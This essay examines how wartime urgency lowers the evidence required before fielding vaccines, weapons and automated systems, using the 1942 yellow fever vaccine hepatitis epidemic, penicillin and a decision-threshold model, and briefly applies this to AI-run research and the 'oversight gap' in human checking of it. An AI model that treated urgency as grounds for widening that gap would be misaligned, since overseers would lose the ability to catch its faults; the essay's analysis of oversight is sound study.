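# How wartime urgency has lowered the standard of proof for new technology, and what that suggests for AI research done by AI

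## What does it mean to trust a technology before it is verified?

In wars and military emergencies, governments have used medicines, weapons and automatic systems on less evidence than they would have required in peacetime. The usual example is the US Army's yellow fever vaccine of 1942. The Army did not know which troops it would send to the tropics, so it vaccinated all of them. The vaccine contained human blood serum, and doctors had already published reports of jaundice after such vaccinations. Some of the serum carried the hepatitis B virus, and about 50,000 soldiers fell ill, according to *A serologic follow-up of the 1942 epidemic of post-vaccination hepatitis* (1987), for which researchers tested veterans' blood four decades later.

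Haste of this kind can be reasonable. Testing takes time, and a technology that works helps nobody until it is used. In a war, the harm from that delay can be large.

### Trust, reliance and verification

In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, the philosopher Nguyen describes one form of trust as relying on something without thinking about whether it is reliable. People walking on firm ground trust it this way. In a muddy field full of gopher holes, they still rely on the ground but no longer trust it, so they look before each step. In an emergency, people often have to rely on something untested because they have no alternative, but they can still ask whether it works.

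Nguyen also argues that people have to take a great deal on trust, since nobody has the time or attention to question everything. A soldier waiting for an injection cannot examine the serum. With verification, a few people question a technology thoroughly so that everyone else can reasonably trust it. If those few skip the checks, the others seldom find out and go on trusting it.

To verify a technology is to gather evidence, apart from its makers' assurances, that it does what people trust it to do. A laboratory test may show only that a device works for the engineers who built it. In an operational test, ordinary users try it in conditions like those of real use. *Title 10* of the U.S. Code, the federal law on the armed forces, defines an operational test of a weapon as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" of whether it is effective and suitable for "typical military users".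 Manufacturers and the officials who buy weapons both have reasons to want a pass, and the law limits their influence over the tests. It makes a civilian director, independent of those officials, responsible for testing policy, and the director may go to the Secretary of Defense without anyone's approval. For major programmes, it also bars the manufacturer's employees from helping conduct the test, except to the extent that they will also help run or maintain the system in combat.

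Fielding a technology means putting it into real use by troops, patients or staff. The evidence threshold is how likely the technology must be to work before anyone fields it. Officials rarely write the threshold down as a number, but every decision to field implies one. It should depend on how much harm a mistake would do, so an injection for millions of healthy people should have a higher threshold than a new tent design.

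Delegation is letting a machine make or shape a decision that a person used to make. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) sets a fuller standard for doing it well, in which whoever hands over a task also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability, and makes each party's role and limits clear. Actual handovers can fall short of that standard, as when a commander remains answerable for a decision that a machine has in practice already made.

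### Three ways to lower a standard

"Lower standards" can mean three things, and they can occur together or apart.

Armies can run fewer or shorter tests before fielding a technology, or they can test it in combat. Ukraine's government-backed accelerator for defence technology, Brave1, invites foreign firms to try their weapons at the front through a programme called "Test in Ukraine". Brave1's head, quoted in Sullivan's (2026) *Military AI as ‘Abnormal’ Technology*, says the attraction is that firms don't have to wait months for permits and get feedback from military experts almost immediately. Such a programme produces evidence under more realistic conditions than any firing range offers, but it gives up the chance to find a fault before somebody's life depends on the weapon. Sullivan, who teaches law at the US Military Academy, points out that Ukrainian soldiers and civilians suffer the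 consequences when a product fails.

Governments can also set aside a rule, such as a patient's right to refuse an experimental drug or the certificate that software needs before it may run on a military network. This may not change the evidence for the technology. Giving patients a drug without their consent wrongs them even if the drug works, and uncertified software may be sound. In a January strategy memorandum, the Department of War (2026), as the US Department of Defense now calls itself, set up a "Barrier Removal Board" to speed the adoption of AI by waiving such requirements. The board can waive only "non-statutory" requirements, so it cannot by itself waive the operational tests that Congress has written into law for major weapons.

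Finally, people can hand their judgment to a machine without knowing how reliable it is in that setting, even if it has passed every test it was given elsewhere. Testing a missile battery on its ability to pick out enemy aircraft on a range doesn't show how it will perform when the sky is full of friendly ones. In Gaza, Sullivan writes, AI tools helped the Israeli military go from identifying 50 targets a year to 100 a day, and outsiders cannot determine how accurate those tools are.

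The remedies differ too. More testing does nothing for a patient who was never asked for consent, and a certificate helps little if its holders use the machine for a decision that nobody tested it on.

### How to tell whether urgency was the cause

A technology can fail in wartime for reasons unrelated to the war. A fair comparison uses the peacetime rules of the same period, because almost any medicine from the 1940s looks rushed by today's rules.

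The yellow fever vaccine does not fit that comparison neatly. The National Library of Medicine notes that the Rockefeller Foundation's laboratory developed it with human serum in 1937, four years before the United States entered the war, and that it had sporadically caused hepatitis before 1942. Peacetime practice had therefore tolerated the defect. The war increased the number of people exposed. An order of January 1941 covered only troops stationed in the tropical parts of the Western Hemisphere, but by early April 1942 the makers had supplied 7 million doses to American and British forces, according to Thomas, Lorenzetti and Spragins (2013), in *Mortality and Morbidity Among Military Personnel and Civilians*.

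Peacetime licensing has let through faults of the same kind. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* recounts that Cutter Laboratories in California received a licence to make the new Salk polio vaccine in April 1955, and that some of the batches given to children contained live poliovirus. The case shows that such a failure can happen without a war, but it leaves open whether urgency is necessary, because the United States was in the middle of polio epidemics.

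If people ignored a warning when they had time to act on it, something besides haste was at work. Thomas and colleagues trace reports of jaundice after vaccination back to 1885, when 191 of 1,289 workers at a Bremen shipyard developed it in the months after a smallpox vaccination. According to *The 1942 Massive Contamination of Yellow Fever Vaccine*, scientists making the same yellow fever vaccine in Rio de Janeiro found the contamination in 1940, removed human serum from their process, and failed to persuade their American colleagues to do the same. The paper attributes this failure to arrogance, because the Americans believed in their own technical superiority and distrusted a warning from a "less developed" country. If this is right, more time would not have helped much.

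Thomas and colleagues give a different reason. They say that the Rockefeller scientists knew about the serum-free vaccine but passed it over because it had not yet completed full field tests. The scientists required strong evidence for the replacement but no new evidence for the vaccine they already had, which suggests that the problem was not simply too little testing. The two explanations are compatible, and urgency is not the original cause of the fault in either. Urgency does explain why so many people received the vaccine so quickly, and it may explain why nobody stopped to finish testing the alternative.

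Enthusiasm is another possible explanation, besides urgency, for trusting a technology too early, and it occurs in peacetime too. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* documents decades of it in the United States. Naval officers and contractors promised that the rail gun, which fires projectiles by electromagnetic force, would transform war at sea. The Navy spent about $500 million on it over fifteen years and cancelled it in 2021, partly because the barrels wore out too fast. Those promises were as inflated as many made in wartime, but the Navy had fifteen years to find the gun's flaws before any crew had to depend on it. War may do much of its damage by removing the time to find such flaws, even where it doesn't make people more optimistic.

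Officials sometimes explicitly cite urgency as their reason for accepting less proof. In its memorandum, the Department of War lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" to eliminate, and tells staff to weigh risks "as if we were at war" and to treat slowness as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". (Alignment, in AI research, is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend; the memorandum does not define it.) *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, the department's own news report by Lopez, quotes Secretary Pete Hegseth calling such barriers "operational risks". The memorandum is dated 9 January 2026, seven weeks before American forces began operations against Iran, so officials can adopt a wartime threshold before there is a war. The memorandum is good evidence of what they intended, but it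 cannot show which systems later got less testing, or how much less.

### Why the cases give no failure rate

Nobody can calculate the failure rate of rushed technologies from the historical record, because disasters get into it far more easily than successes do. After a disaster, investigators look for corners that somebody cut. When a rushed technology works, people forget that it was rushed.

A historian could count the yellow fever vaccine as a rushed failure or a rushed success. *The 1942 Massive Contamination of Yellow Fever Vaccine* calls the vaccine, based on the weakened virus strain 17D, an excellent one that scientists produced "in record time", and *The US Military Commitment to Vaccine Development* describes the yellow fever vaccine of the 1930s as still in use. The tally also depends on whether the historian counts vaccines or manufacturing lots. In the Army figures that Thomas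 and colleagues reproduce, 9 of 117 lots caused nearly nine-tenths of the jaundice, so the historian could record one bad vaccine or 108 lots that did comparatively little harm.

Historical accounts could badly misrepresent how often rushed technologies fail, as some invented numbers show. Suppose armies rush 100 technologies into use and 5 of them fail. If historians write up four in five of the failures as cases of haste, but only one in fifty of the successes, their books will contain four failures and about two successes, and a reader will conclude that two-thirds of rushed technologies fail. Now suppose that 50 of the 100 fail and that historians are twice as likely to write up a failure as a success. Failures will again make up two-thirds of the cases in the books. In general, the share of failures in the books is aF/(aF + bS), where F and S are the numbers of failures and successes,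 and a and b are the chances, which nobody knows, that a failure or a success gets written up.

The error can run in either direction, because failures go missing too. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* says little is heard today of innovations that proved not worth the trouble. Secrecy hides other failures. Sullivan notes that classification keeps outside researchers from the data they would need to judge military AI. Some failures go unnoticed even by the people they affect. When researchers tested veterans in 1985, 76 per cent of those who had received the suspect vaccine and stayed well had antibodies to hepatitis B. This led to an estimate of about 330,000 infections, most of them without jaundice. If the virus had caused only infections without jaundice, it would have been a silent fault, a defect that gives no visible sign in ordinary use and so is not corrected by experience.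 Even the visible illness took two to five months to appear. Science News' *Millions of Doses of Yellow Fever Vaccine Protect Army* came out on 28 March 1942, a week after investigators had flown to San Francisco to find out why soldiers were developing jaundice.

Even if we knew the true failure rate, we would still have to compare it with the failure rate of properly tested technologies and with the harm that waiting would have done. Cases are better for learning how people missed a fault and what eventually revealed it, and pairs of cases are best. For example, Brazil and the United States made the same vaccine with the same dangerous ingredient, but the Brazilians found the fault two years earlier because they followed up the people they had vaccinated.

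### Delegated AI research

AI developers now face a similar choice about research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results, and AI can do part of the work at each step. In delegated AI research, AI systems choose, run or judge experiments with little human checking. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between handing over the work, its review, and the decisions about what to pursue or release. It reports that AI agents led 26 per cent of research and development at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, by August 2026, while people kept the most consequential decisions.

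Chan and colleagues use the term "oversight gap" for the difference between the checking that AI research done by AI needs and the checking it gets. A war would give governments and companies a reason to let this gap widen. Would they do so? And does the history of vaccines, weapons and automatic systems suggest that anyone would notice a fault in the research before much depended on it?

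## When is it reasonable to accept less proof in a war?

A simple model can show when haste is reasonable. It weighs the benefit that testing postpones against the harm of fielding something faulty.

Suppose a technology works with probability p. If it works, it brings a benefit B each month beyond what troops or patients already have. If it doesn't work, fielding it does harm H. A test takes T months and always gives the right answer.

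If the technology works, fielding it now gains T extra months of benefit, or BT, compared with testing it first. This is the cost of delay. If the technology is faulty, fielding it now costs H, which the test would have prevented. On average, then, fielding now is better when

pBT > (1 − p)H

Solving for p gives the evidence threshold:

p* = H/(H + BT)

Medicine has a closely related formula. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) describes a classic rule by Pauker and Kassirer for doctors who are unsure of a diagnosis. The doctor should treat once the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. Replacing B with BT in this rule gives the earlier formula.

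### What urgency does to the threshold

The table uses invented numbers and a test of six months. War multiplies the monthly benefit by ten.

| Situation | Monthly benefit B | Harm H | Threshold p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peace, limited harm | 5 | 100 | 0.77 |
| War, limited harm | 50 | 100 | 0.25 |
| Peace, very large harm | 5 | 10,000 | 0.997 |
| War, very large harm | 50 | 10,000 | 0.97 |

If a fault would do limited harm, a device with an even chance of working should wait in peacetime but go to the front in wartime. If the harm would be very large, officials in wartime still need to be 97 per cent sure that the device works, so few untested technologies would qualify. War raises the tolerable chance of such a fault from 0.3 to 3 per cent, but urgency cannot justify using a merely promising technology when a fault would be catastrophic or impossible to undo.

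The model leaves a lot out. It treats a technology as either working or faulty, where "working" means both effective and safe. It adds up benefits and harms regardless of who bears them, so it does not account for consent. It also holds B fixed, but in a race between states, each side's haste may change what the other stands to lose by waiting.

The least realistic assumption is that the test is perfect. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) drops it and compares three options: withhold the treatment, test first, or treat without testing. Suppose the peacetime device with limited harm would be useful for 24 months, and the test passes 90 per cent of working devices and 20 per cent of faulty ones. Officials should then shelve the device if p is below about 0.20, test it if p is between 0.20 and 0.67, and field it untested if p is higher. The upper limit was 0.77 with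 a perfect test, and it falls because a poor test is less worth waiting for. Below the lower limit, even a pass would not be strong enough evidence to justify fielding the device.

### How strict should a drug trial be?

Clinical trials sometimes pass a drug that does not work (a false positive) and sometimes reject one that works. With a fixed number of patients, making one error rarer makes the other more common. Regulators conventionally allow an ineffective drug a 2.5 per cent chance of passing, whatever the disease.

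Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated which false-positive rate in the US Food and Drug Administration's drug approvals would minimise the expected harm to patients. The best rate was between 23.9 and 27.8 per cent for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal. It was between 1.2 and 1.5 per cent for prostate cancer, which is much less deadly, so the usual standard is too lax for that disease.

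An earlier working paper with the same title, by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), explains the method in detail. It scores the severity of each disease from 0 to 1, using deaths and years lived with disability. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71, cirrhosis of the liver 0.49, and diabetes and prostate cancer 0.05 each. The side effects of medical treatment score 0.07. Rejecting a good drug for pancreatic cancer therefore does each patient about ten times as much harm as approving a useless one. The calculation also counts the harm to trial patients who take a useless drug, and the delay that each extra trial patient adds for everyone else. It then finds the trial size and pass mark that minimize expected harm, assuming that half of all candidate drugs work.

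The best false-positive rate was 16.6 per cent for cirrhosis and 1.3 per cent for diabetes. It was above the conventional 2.5 per cent for 20 of the 25 diseases and below it for the other five.

The threshold formula is implicit in this calculation. Once a trial is over, approving the drug minimises expected harm if its probability of working exceeds the harm of side effects divided by the sum of that harm and the severity of the disease. This threshold is 0.07/(0.07 + 0.71), or about 9 per cent, for pancreatic cancer and about 58 per cent for prostate cancer. Only pancreatic cancer drugs with borderline results would have a probability of working as low as 9 per cent. On the paper's assumptions, about 78 per cent of all the pancreatic cancer drugs that passed would work.

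This supports accepting weaker proof when the need is greater, but not skipping the trial. Even for pancreatic cancer, the best design has 1,027 patients in each of its two groups.

Chaudhuri, Lo and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian Adaptive Clinical Trials for Anti-Infective Therapeutics during Epidemic Outbreaks*, applied the method to an emergency. When each patient in their Covid-19 simulation infected four people instead of two, the optimal false-positive rate for a drug rose from 7.1 to 17.3 per cent, and the optimal trial size fell from 242 patients per group to 158. Starting the trial earlier, when one person in 10,000 was infected instead of one in 1,000, lowered the optimal false-positive rate from 7.1 to 1.2 per cent.

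Some of Chaudhuri and colleagues' results are hard to accept. For a vaccine against a disease as deadly as MERS, a coronavirus infection, one scenario recommends a trial with seven people per group and a 79 per cent chance of passing a useless vaccine. The chance is so high because, in the simulation, a useless vaccine does harm only by leading people to think they are protected and drop their precautions. The simulation leaves out injuries from the vaccine itself, so the researchers recommend speed for treatments "known to be safe". The Army's 1942 yellow fever vaccine would have done well in such a calculation, since its fault was a contaminant and not a failure to protect against yellow fever.

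### Where the model misleads

The formula takes p as given, but in practice somebody has to estimate it, and that person often wants the technology. Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that the classic rule assumes that probabilities and values are independent. This assumption is less likely to hold in war, because people who badly need something to work may find it easier to believe that it does. Users as well as makers can overrate a technology, for example through automation bias.

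Even an honest estimate of the chance that a technology works may be too high if it rests on early tests. The Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E, observes that soldiers' use of equipment often reveals failures that more structured tests would have missed. Small errors in the estimate can matter a great deal. When Montazerhodjat and Lo raised the assumed chance that a pancreatic cancer drug works from 50 to 60 per cent, the best false-positive rate to accept rose from 27.9 to 51.2 per cent.

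One protection is to estimate a project's chance of success from the record of similar projects instead of its makers' hopes. Chaudhuri and colleagues did this with historical success rates of 23 per cent for drugs against infections and 40 per cent for vaccines. A typical vaccine would pass the invented wartime threshold of 0.25, and a typical drug would narrowly fail.

H also varies with how soon someone notices a fault. If a fault does 10 units of harm a month, then with the wartime benefit of 50 and a six-month test, the threshold is 0.03 when users notice the fault within a month, 0.25 when they need ten months, and 0.80 when they need ten years. Ten years is realistic for some medicines. *Post-marketing withdrawal of anti-obesity medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* examined drugs that regulators or makers had taken off the market, and found a median of ten years between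 a drug's launch and the first report of the harmful reaction. Only about a quarter of the reports came within two years. These are all drugs that failed, so the findings don't show how common such faults are.

Faults do less harm when they are visible. The US Army obtained nearly 10,000 augmented-reality headsets that do not meet soldiers' needs and will go into storage, according to the GAO, the audit office of Congress. This wasted a lot of money, but soldiers will not rely on the headsets in combat.

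The risk of a hidden fault justifies testing a technology before using it only if the test can find the fault. Six months of ordinary trials would miss a reaction that takes years to appear. The remedy then is to follow up the people who use the technology, as the Brazilian makers of the yellow fever vaccine did.

### Fielding first and testing afterwards

Officials can field a technology while still testing it, although in the model they must choose one or the other. The FDA has allowed this for drugs since 1992 through its accelerated approval programme. The agency approves a drug for a serious disease based on an indirect sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, and requires the maker to confirm the benefit in a further trial.

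The gains can be large. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) studied about 179,000 patients in Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, who got cancer drugs early in this way. It estimates that early access added 76,164 years of life. Three of the 90 approvals accounted for 68 per cent of the gain. Fewer than half of the patients received a drug for a use in which it prolonged survival, and 17 per cent received one for a use that was no longer approved by the end of the study. A few large successes can thus justify a policy under which most attempts bring little benefit, provided the failures are not too harmful and someone stops them.

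Drugs approved on less proof can take years to withdraw. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) looked at 166 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs between 1992 and 2022. By August 2024, 30 had been withdrawn, after a median of 3.8 years on the market. The median time to a final decision was 3.0 years if the confirming trial was already under way when the FDA gave its approval, and 6.0 years if it was not. Makers of better drugs may start their trials sooner, so the early start may not explain the whole difference. Still, a maker that already has its drug on the market has less reason to hurry. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* found that 18 of 67 American approvals still awaiting confirmation had passed their deadline.

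Chaudhuri and colleagues suggest a way to make withdrawal easier. In a crisis, regulators would license a product for one or two years, for use in a defined group of patients, and require regular reports of results. The licence would lapse unless the evidence justified a normal one, so regulators would no longer need a reason to remove the product.

### Making the test shorter

The testing time, T, can also be shortened. With the wartime benefit of 50 and a harm of 100, cutting the test from six months to two raises the threshold from 0.25 to 0.50, so many technologies that would have been worth fielding untested become worth testing first. Governments can often shorten tests by paying for more test sites, staff and volunteers. In the epidemic simulation, recruiting patients faster led to larger trials and a lower false-positive rate, because the evidence arrived while it could still help.

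Better organisation can save time as well. According to Simmons (2020) in *COVID-19 Treatments*, the ethicists Alex John London and Jonathan Kimmelman warned early in the pandemic that hundreds of separate studies would duplicate one another. They urged researchers to test several treatments side by side in large shared trials, and urged doctors to join those trials instead of running small studies without a control group.

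Officials may also overestimate how much testing delays weapons. The Pentagon's test office and its procurement branch each studied complaints about such delays, and both concluded that testing does not cause major delays or undue costs, according to *DOTE FY2011*, the test office's 2011 annual report. The test office has an interest in that conclusion, but the procurement branch had good reason to find the opposite. However, the studies covered ordinary weapons programmes, and a delay that is minor in a ten-year programme could matter a great deal in a war.

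### A lower threshold or a distorted estimate?

Two officials can field the same device on the same evidence, one with good reason and the other by mistake. Suppose the evidence gives the device an even chance of working, failure would do 100 units of harm, and testing would take six months. The first official is at war, where a working device brings a benefit of 50 units a month, so fielding it is worthwhile if its chance of working is above 0.25. At even odds, fielding it gains 100 units on average. The second official is at peace, where the monthly benefit is 5 and the threshold is 0.77, but mistakenly believes the chance of working is 0.8. This official expects fielding the device to gain 4 units on average, but it actually loses 35.

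The first official has lowered the threshold for a good reason, while the second has a distorted estimate of p. A war can produce both a lower threshold and a distorted estimate, which is most dangerous when the possible harm is very large. If the harm is 10,000 units and the benefit is at its wartime level, an official who puts p at 0.98 will field the device. If p is actually 0.90, the expected loss is 730 units.

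The distinction also shows how two opposing views about emergencies can both be right. London and Kimmelman argue that a crisis is no excuse for low-quality research, while Lo and his co-authors would accept far more false positives in one. Officials can judge how much risk they are taking when they rely on a small, well-designed trial with a 17 per cent false-positive rate. They can't do that with a badly designed or selectively reported study, which may raise their estimate of p without giving them any real information.

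Officials can also get B wrong. The Department of War told its staff to weigh risks "as if we were at war", but the lower threshold this produces is justified only if delay would do as much harm as it does in wartime.

The two officials should behave differently after fielding the device. The first knows it may well be faulty, and so has reason to keep testing it, limit the number of users and prepare to withdraw it. The second thinks the matter is nearly settled and will see further tests as a waste of time. A historian can look for these differences in the records, and can check whether confidence in a technology rose before the war because of new evidence, or during the war without new evidence.

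## What happened when barely tested medicines were given to soldiers?

The Army's yellow fever vaccine had passed many tests by 1942, but none could have found the hepatitis virus in it. At the Rockefeller Foundation's laboratory in New York, staff checked every lot for bacteria and injected samples into mice, guinea pigs and monkeys, which they watched for up to 30 days. Hepatitis B does not make these animals ill. The laboratory also put a leaflet in each package to request reports of bad reactions, and blood from one in every hundred people vaccinated, taken a month after the injection. The samples showed that about 95 per cent had become immune to yellow fever. Jaundice took at least two months to appear, so a check at one month missed it.

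Sawyer, Meyer and colleagues describe these checks in *Jaundice in Army Personnel in the Western Region of the United States*, their report on the investigation that followed. Wilbur Sawyer ran the division of the Rockefeller Foundation that made the vaccine, so he was partly judging his own decisions.

### Why the vaccine contained human serum

The vaccine was a living virus, weakened by years of growth in the laboratory. The virus dies quickly in water or salt solution, and a dose with too little live virus leaves people unprotected. Serum, the clear fluid that separates from clotted blood, keeps the virus alive longer. The makers chose human serum because animal serum caused more reactions. Each dose contained about 0.04 millilitres of serum, less than a drop.

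The vaccine had been widely tested by the standards of the time. Researchers had tried the virus strain on eight volunteers and then, by June 1939, on 1.3 million people in Brazil, and had observed no jaundice. But each new batch of serum came from different donors, so the safety of earlier lots was weak evidence that the next one would be safe.

### The outbreaks in England and Brazil

Jaundice had also followed earlier yellow fever vaccines. In England, the doctors Findlay and MacCallum had reported 89 cases among about 3,100 people by 1938. In 1937, as Thomas and colleagues recount, they considered whether a hidden virus in the injections was the cause, but thought the evidence against it "very strong". By 1940 Findlay had concluded that human serum was the only possible source. He believed the serum had contaminated his stock of yellow fever virus, so he replaced the stock with a new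 one from New York. He then vaccinated 8,000 people without a case of jaundice, and continued to use serum.

In October 1939, jaundice broke out among Brazilians who had received one lot of the vaccine. The serum in that lot came from nine healthy donors with no history of jaundice, and the makers had filtered and heated it. Two more bad lots were found in May 1940. A study of the three lots covered 1,072 cases and at least 32 deaths. The same lot gave jaundice to 32 per cent of recipients in one Brazilian town but 6 per cent in Bolivia, so the investigators suspected that something in the vaccine was acting together with something local. When they resumed production at the end of 1940, they used new virus stock and left out the serum.

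Then, in the summer of 1941, reports arrived of encephalitis, an inflammation of the brain, among people who had received the serum-free vaccine, and at least one child died. Brazil suspended vaccination for several months. Researchers eventually blamed the variant of the virus in the new stock rather than the missing serum, but nobody could be sure of that in 1941.

Colombia kept using the serum and vaccinated more than 600,000 people without any jaundice. The donors were volunteers in a Bogotá prison, and staff watched them for signs of jaundice for a month or more after taking their blood. The New York laboratory chose Colombian virus stock for its own mass production because of this record, but it did not adopt the month's wait and usually used up each week's serum by the end of the following week.

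### From a tropical precaution to the whole Army

In June 1940, American planners asked the Rockefeller Foundation to keep 100,000 doses of yellow fever vaccine in stock. An epidemic in Sudan, with 15,000 reported cases, then led Britain to place large orders. Sawyer advised the government to set up a second source. According to Thomas and colleagues, while Sawyer was in Europe, the foundation's president, Raymond Fosdick, told the Surgeon General that the foundation could make all the vaccine the forces needed, free of charge. The Rockefeller Archive Center's *The Long Road to the Yellow Fever Vaccine* calls the offer a patriotic gesture.

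Monthly shipments rose from about 57,000 doses in January 1941 to 1.29 million in March 1942. The laboratory now needed 8 to 10 litres of serum a week. A professor at Johns Hopkins University found donors in Baltimore, mostly medical students, junior doctors, nurses and technicians. Serum was almost always short, which usually limited production. One donor, a doctor, had left hospital less than six weeks earlier after an attack of jaundice. He later said his eyes had still been yellow when he gave blood.

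After Pearl Harbor, the Army extended yellow fever vaccination from troops in the tropics to every soldier, partly because Japan might invade areas at risk of the disease. Seton Hall University's *Military Fighting an Invisible Enemy Disease* (1942) lists a news report of 13 February 1942 that Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, had ordered the change. Vaccine shipments to the Army rose from 12,000 doses in October 1941 to 787,000 in February 1942. Between 5 and 9 February, the laboratory prepared lots 367, 368 and 369, which together caused more than half of the jaundice cases that the Army later matched to a lot.

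### The epidemic and its source

On 27 February, Army doctors at Camp Polk in Louisiana vaccinated many troops with lot 369. In early April, blood tests on 135 of the men showed that all but two were immune to yellow fever, so the vaccine appeared to have worked. Jaundice broke out about three months after the injections. Thomas and colleagues list 4,083 cases at the camp.

*Yellow fever in the Territory of Hawaii* (1943), a memorandum from the Office of the Surgeon General to the Assistant Secretary of War, states that the Army's annual rate of jaundice rose from about 0.5 per 1,000 soldiers in February to 63 in June. Thomas and colleagues report 49,233 hospital admissions for hepatitis in 1942, nearly all due to the yellow fever vaccine, and 84 deaths. Patients stayed in hospital for an average of 49 days, and the Army lost the equivalent of two and a half divisions for that time.

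In a letter from early in the investigation, now held by the National Library of Medicine, Sawyer still hoped that the vaccine was not to blame. The Navy's experience seemed to support him. It had received well over a million doses from the same laboratory and had seen no unusual jaundice. But Army doctors had recorded lot numbers, which explained the difference. Lot 369 led to 96 reported cases per 1,000 doses, while 70 other lots led to fewer than one. By chance, almost all of the worst lots had gone to the Army. The Navy had received 2,000 doses of one of them, and 31 of the 271 sailors recorded as receiving it developed jaundice.

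The investigators found that the three bad lots from February shared serum from 24 donors who had given blood on 30 January. They could question 20 of the donors, one of whom had had jaundice a year earlier. If he was the source, about 250 millilitres of his serum had contaminated some 240,000 doses, because serum was pooled and diluted to make the scarce supply go further.

On 13 April the investigators advised the Army to suspend the later lots for two months, "as far as military exigencies permit". Two days later the Surgeon General stopped all use of the foundation's vaccine. The Army turned to a government laboratory in Montana, which at first supplied the same type of vaccine made with serum from other donors, then switched to a serum-free version in May. The New York laboratory stopped using serum in April, diluting the chick-embryo fluid with distilled water alone, and supplied more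 than 4 million doses that year. The Army traced no jaundice to the serum-free vaccine, but cases kept rising until June because soldiers vaccinated in the winter were still falling ill.

Nobody could count the silent infections until researchers had a blood test for hepatitis B. *A serologic follow-up of the 1942 epidemic of post-vaccination hepatitis* reports tests on 597 veterans from three groups. Among those who had received the suspect vaccine, 97 per cent of the veterans who had developed jaundice had antibodies to the virus, compared with 76 per cent of those who had stayed well. Of the veterans who had received only the serum-free vaccine, 13 per cent had antibodies, presumably from other sources. Antibodies to hepatitis A were about equally common in all three groups, which ruled it out as the cause. The study estimated that there were 330,000 infections, which would mean that roughly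 six in seven never caused jaundice. Very few of the men became permanent carriers, and the researchers found only one.

### Haste or dismissed warnings?

Thomas and colleagues argue that a thorough search of the medical literature would have prevented the disaster. *The 1942 Massive Contamination of Yellow Fever Vaccine* blames American scientists' contempt for a warning from Brazil. But Sawyer and colleagues call the earlier evidence against serum "not at all convincing". Doctors had given many thousands of blood transfusions without reporting jaundice months later. One doctor had transfused blood from jaundiced patients into 15 healthy people, and none fell ill.

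This defence is weaker than it looks. Britain's Ministry of Health pointed out in 1943 that hardly anyone had followed up transfusion patients for long enough to notice delayed jaundice. There were also direct warnings, such as one group of seven children in England who all developed jaundice after receiving serum against measles, three of whom died.

Contempt for Brazil cannot be the whole explanation either. England kept using serum in its own yellow fever vaccine until January 1943, months after the American epidemic, even though an English doctor had been the first to suspect the serum. Reports of encephalitis in Brazil gave the New York laboratory some reason to hesitate over the serum-free vaccine, but they came in the summer of 1941, when mass production with serum was already under way. They can therefore explain only why the laboratory did not switch later.

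In 1940, Soviet doctors reported that 92 of 350 people had developed jaundice after injections of human serum against another fever. That issue of the journal never reached New York's medical libraries, apparently because of the war, and the investigators did not see the warning until the summer of 1942, when they read a translation.

Haste also made serum so scarce that the laboratory had no time to watch donors, and it led the Army to vaccinate men who did not need it. But asking donors about past jaundice would have taken minutes. When investigators later obtained the histories of 367 donors, 23 reported having had jaundice, and all nine of the worst lots apparently contained serum from at least one of them. Turning these donors away might have prevented most of the illness, but not all of it, because 18 milder lots came from donors with no known history of jaundice.

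The Army could also have waited to vaccinate soldiers until it knew where they were going, since immunity develops within about ten days and they could have been vaccinated before they sailed. After the epidemic it adopted roughly that policy. No American soldier caught yellow fever during the war, and few went anywhere near it. A soldier in Louisiana would have lost almost nothing by waiting, so the war did not justify vaccinating him on weaker evidence.

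### Penicillin

Penicillin reached soldiers with much less evidence from humans than the yellow fever vaccine had. In May 1940, Howard Florey's group at Oxford infected eight mice with deadly bacteria and gave penicillin to four of them. Only the treated mice survived. The group's first seriously ill patient, a policeman named Albert Alexander, improved dramatically in February 1941, then relapsed and died when the supply ran out. By August 1941, the group had published results for about ten people. By June 1942, American companies had made only enough penicillin to treat about ten more.

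The US government nevertheless backed mass production of penicillin. American output rose from about 21 billion units in 1943 to 1,663 billion in 1944. While the drug was scarce, most of it went to the armed forces and to research, and a committee of the National Research Council decided which civilians got the rest. Its chairman, the Boston physician Chester Keefer, used the shortage to gather evidence. He supplied penicillin for infections the committee wanted to learn more about, and doctors who received it had to report the outcome. In August 1943, Keefer and his colleagues published the results for 500 cases in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. The Army ran its own studies of infected wounds at military hospitals.

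None of this was a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the drug. For the worst infections, the lack of randomisation hardly mattered. Keefer had co-written a 1941 study of 122 patients with *Staphylococcus aureus* in the blood, 82 per cent of whom died. If penicillin had done nothing, the chance that at least eight of ten such patients would survive was about 1 in 29,000. Selection alone could have produced such a result only if doctors had picked extraordinarily healthy patients. Researchers need far more evidence to detect a small effect. To show reliably that a drug raises survival from 90 to 92 per cent, they need about 3,200 patients in each of two groups.

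Keefer's committee also made a mistake with bacterial endocarditis, a heart infection that was then almost always fatal. It stopped supplying penicillin for the disease because early results were poor. Leo Loewe, a doctor in Brooklyn, got some from the manufacturer, Pfizer, and tried much larger doses with a drug to prevent clotting. In January 1944 he reported seven successes in a row. The committee had correctly concluded from its records that low doses failed, but its rationing made it hard for anyone to find out whether high doses worked.

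### Drugs without consent in the Gulf War

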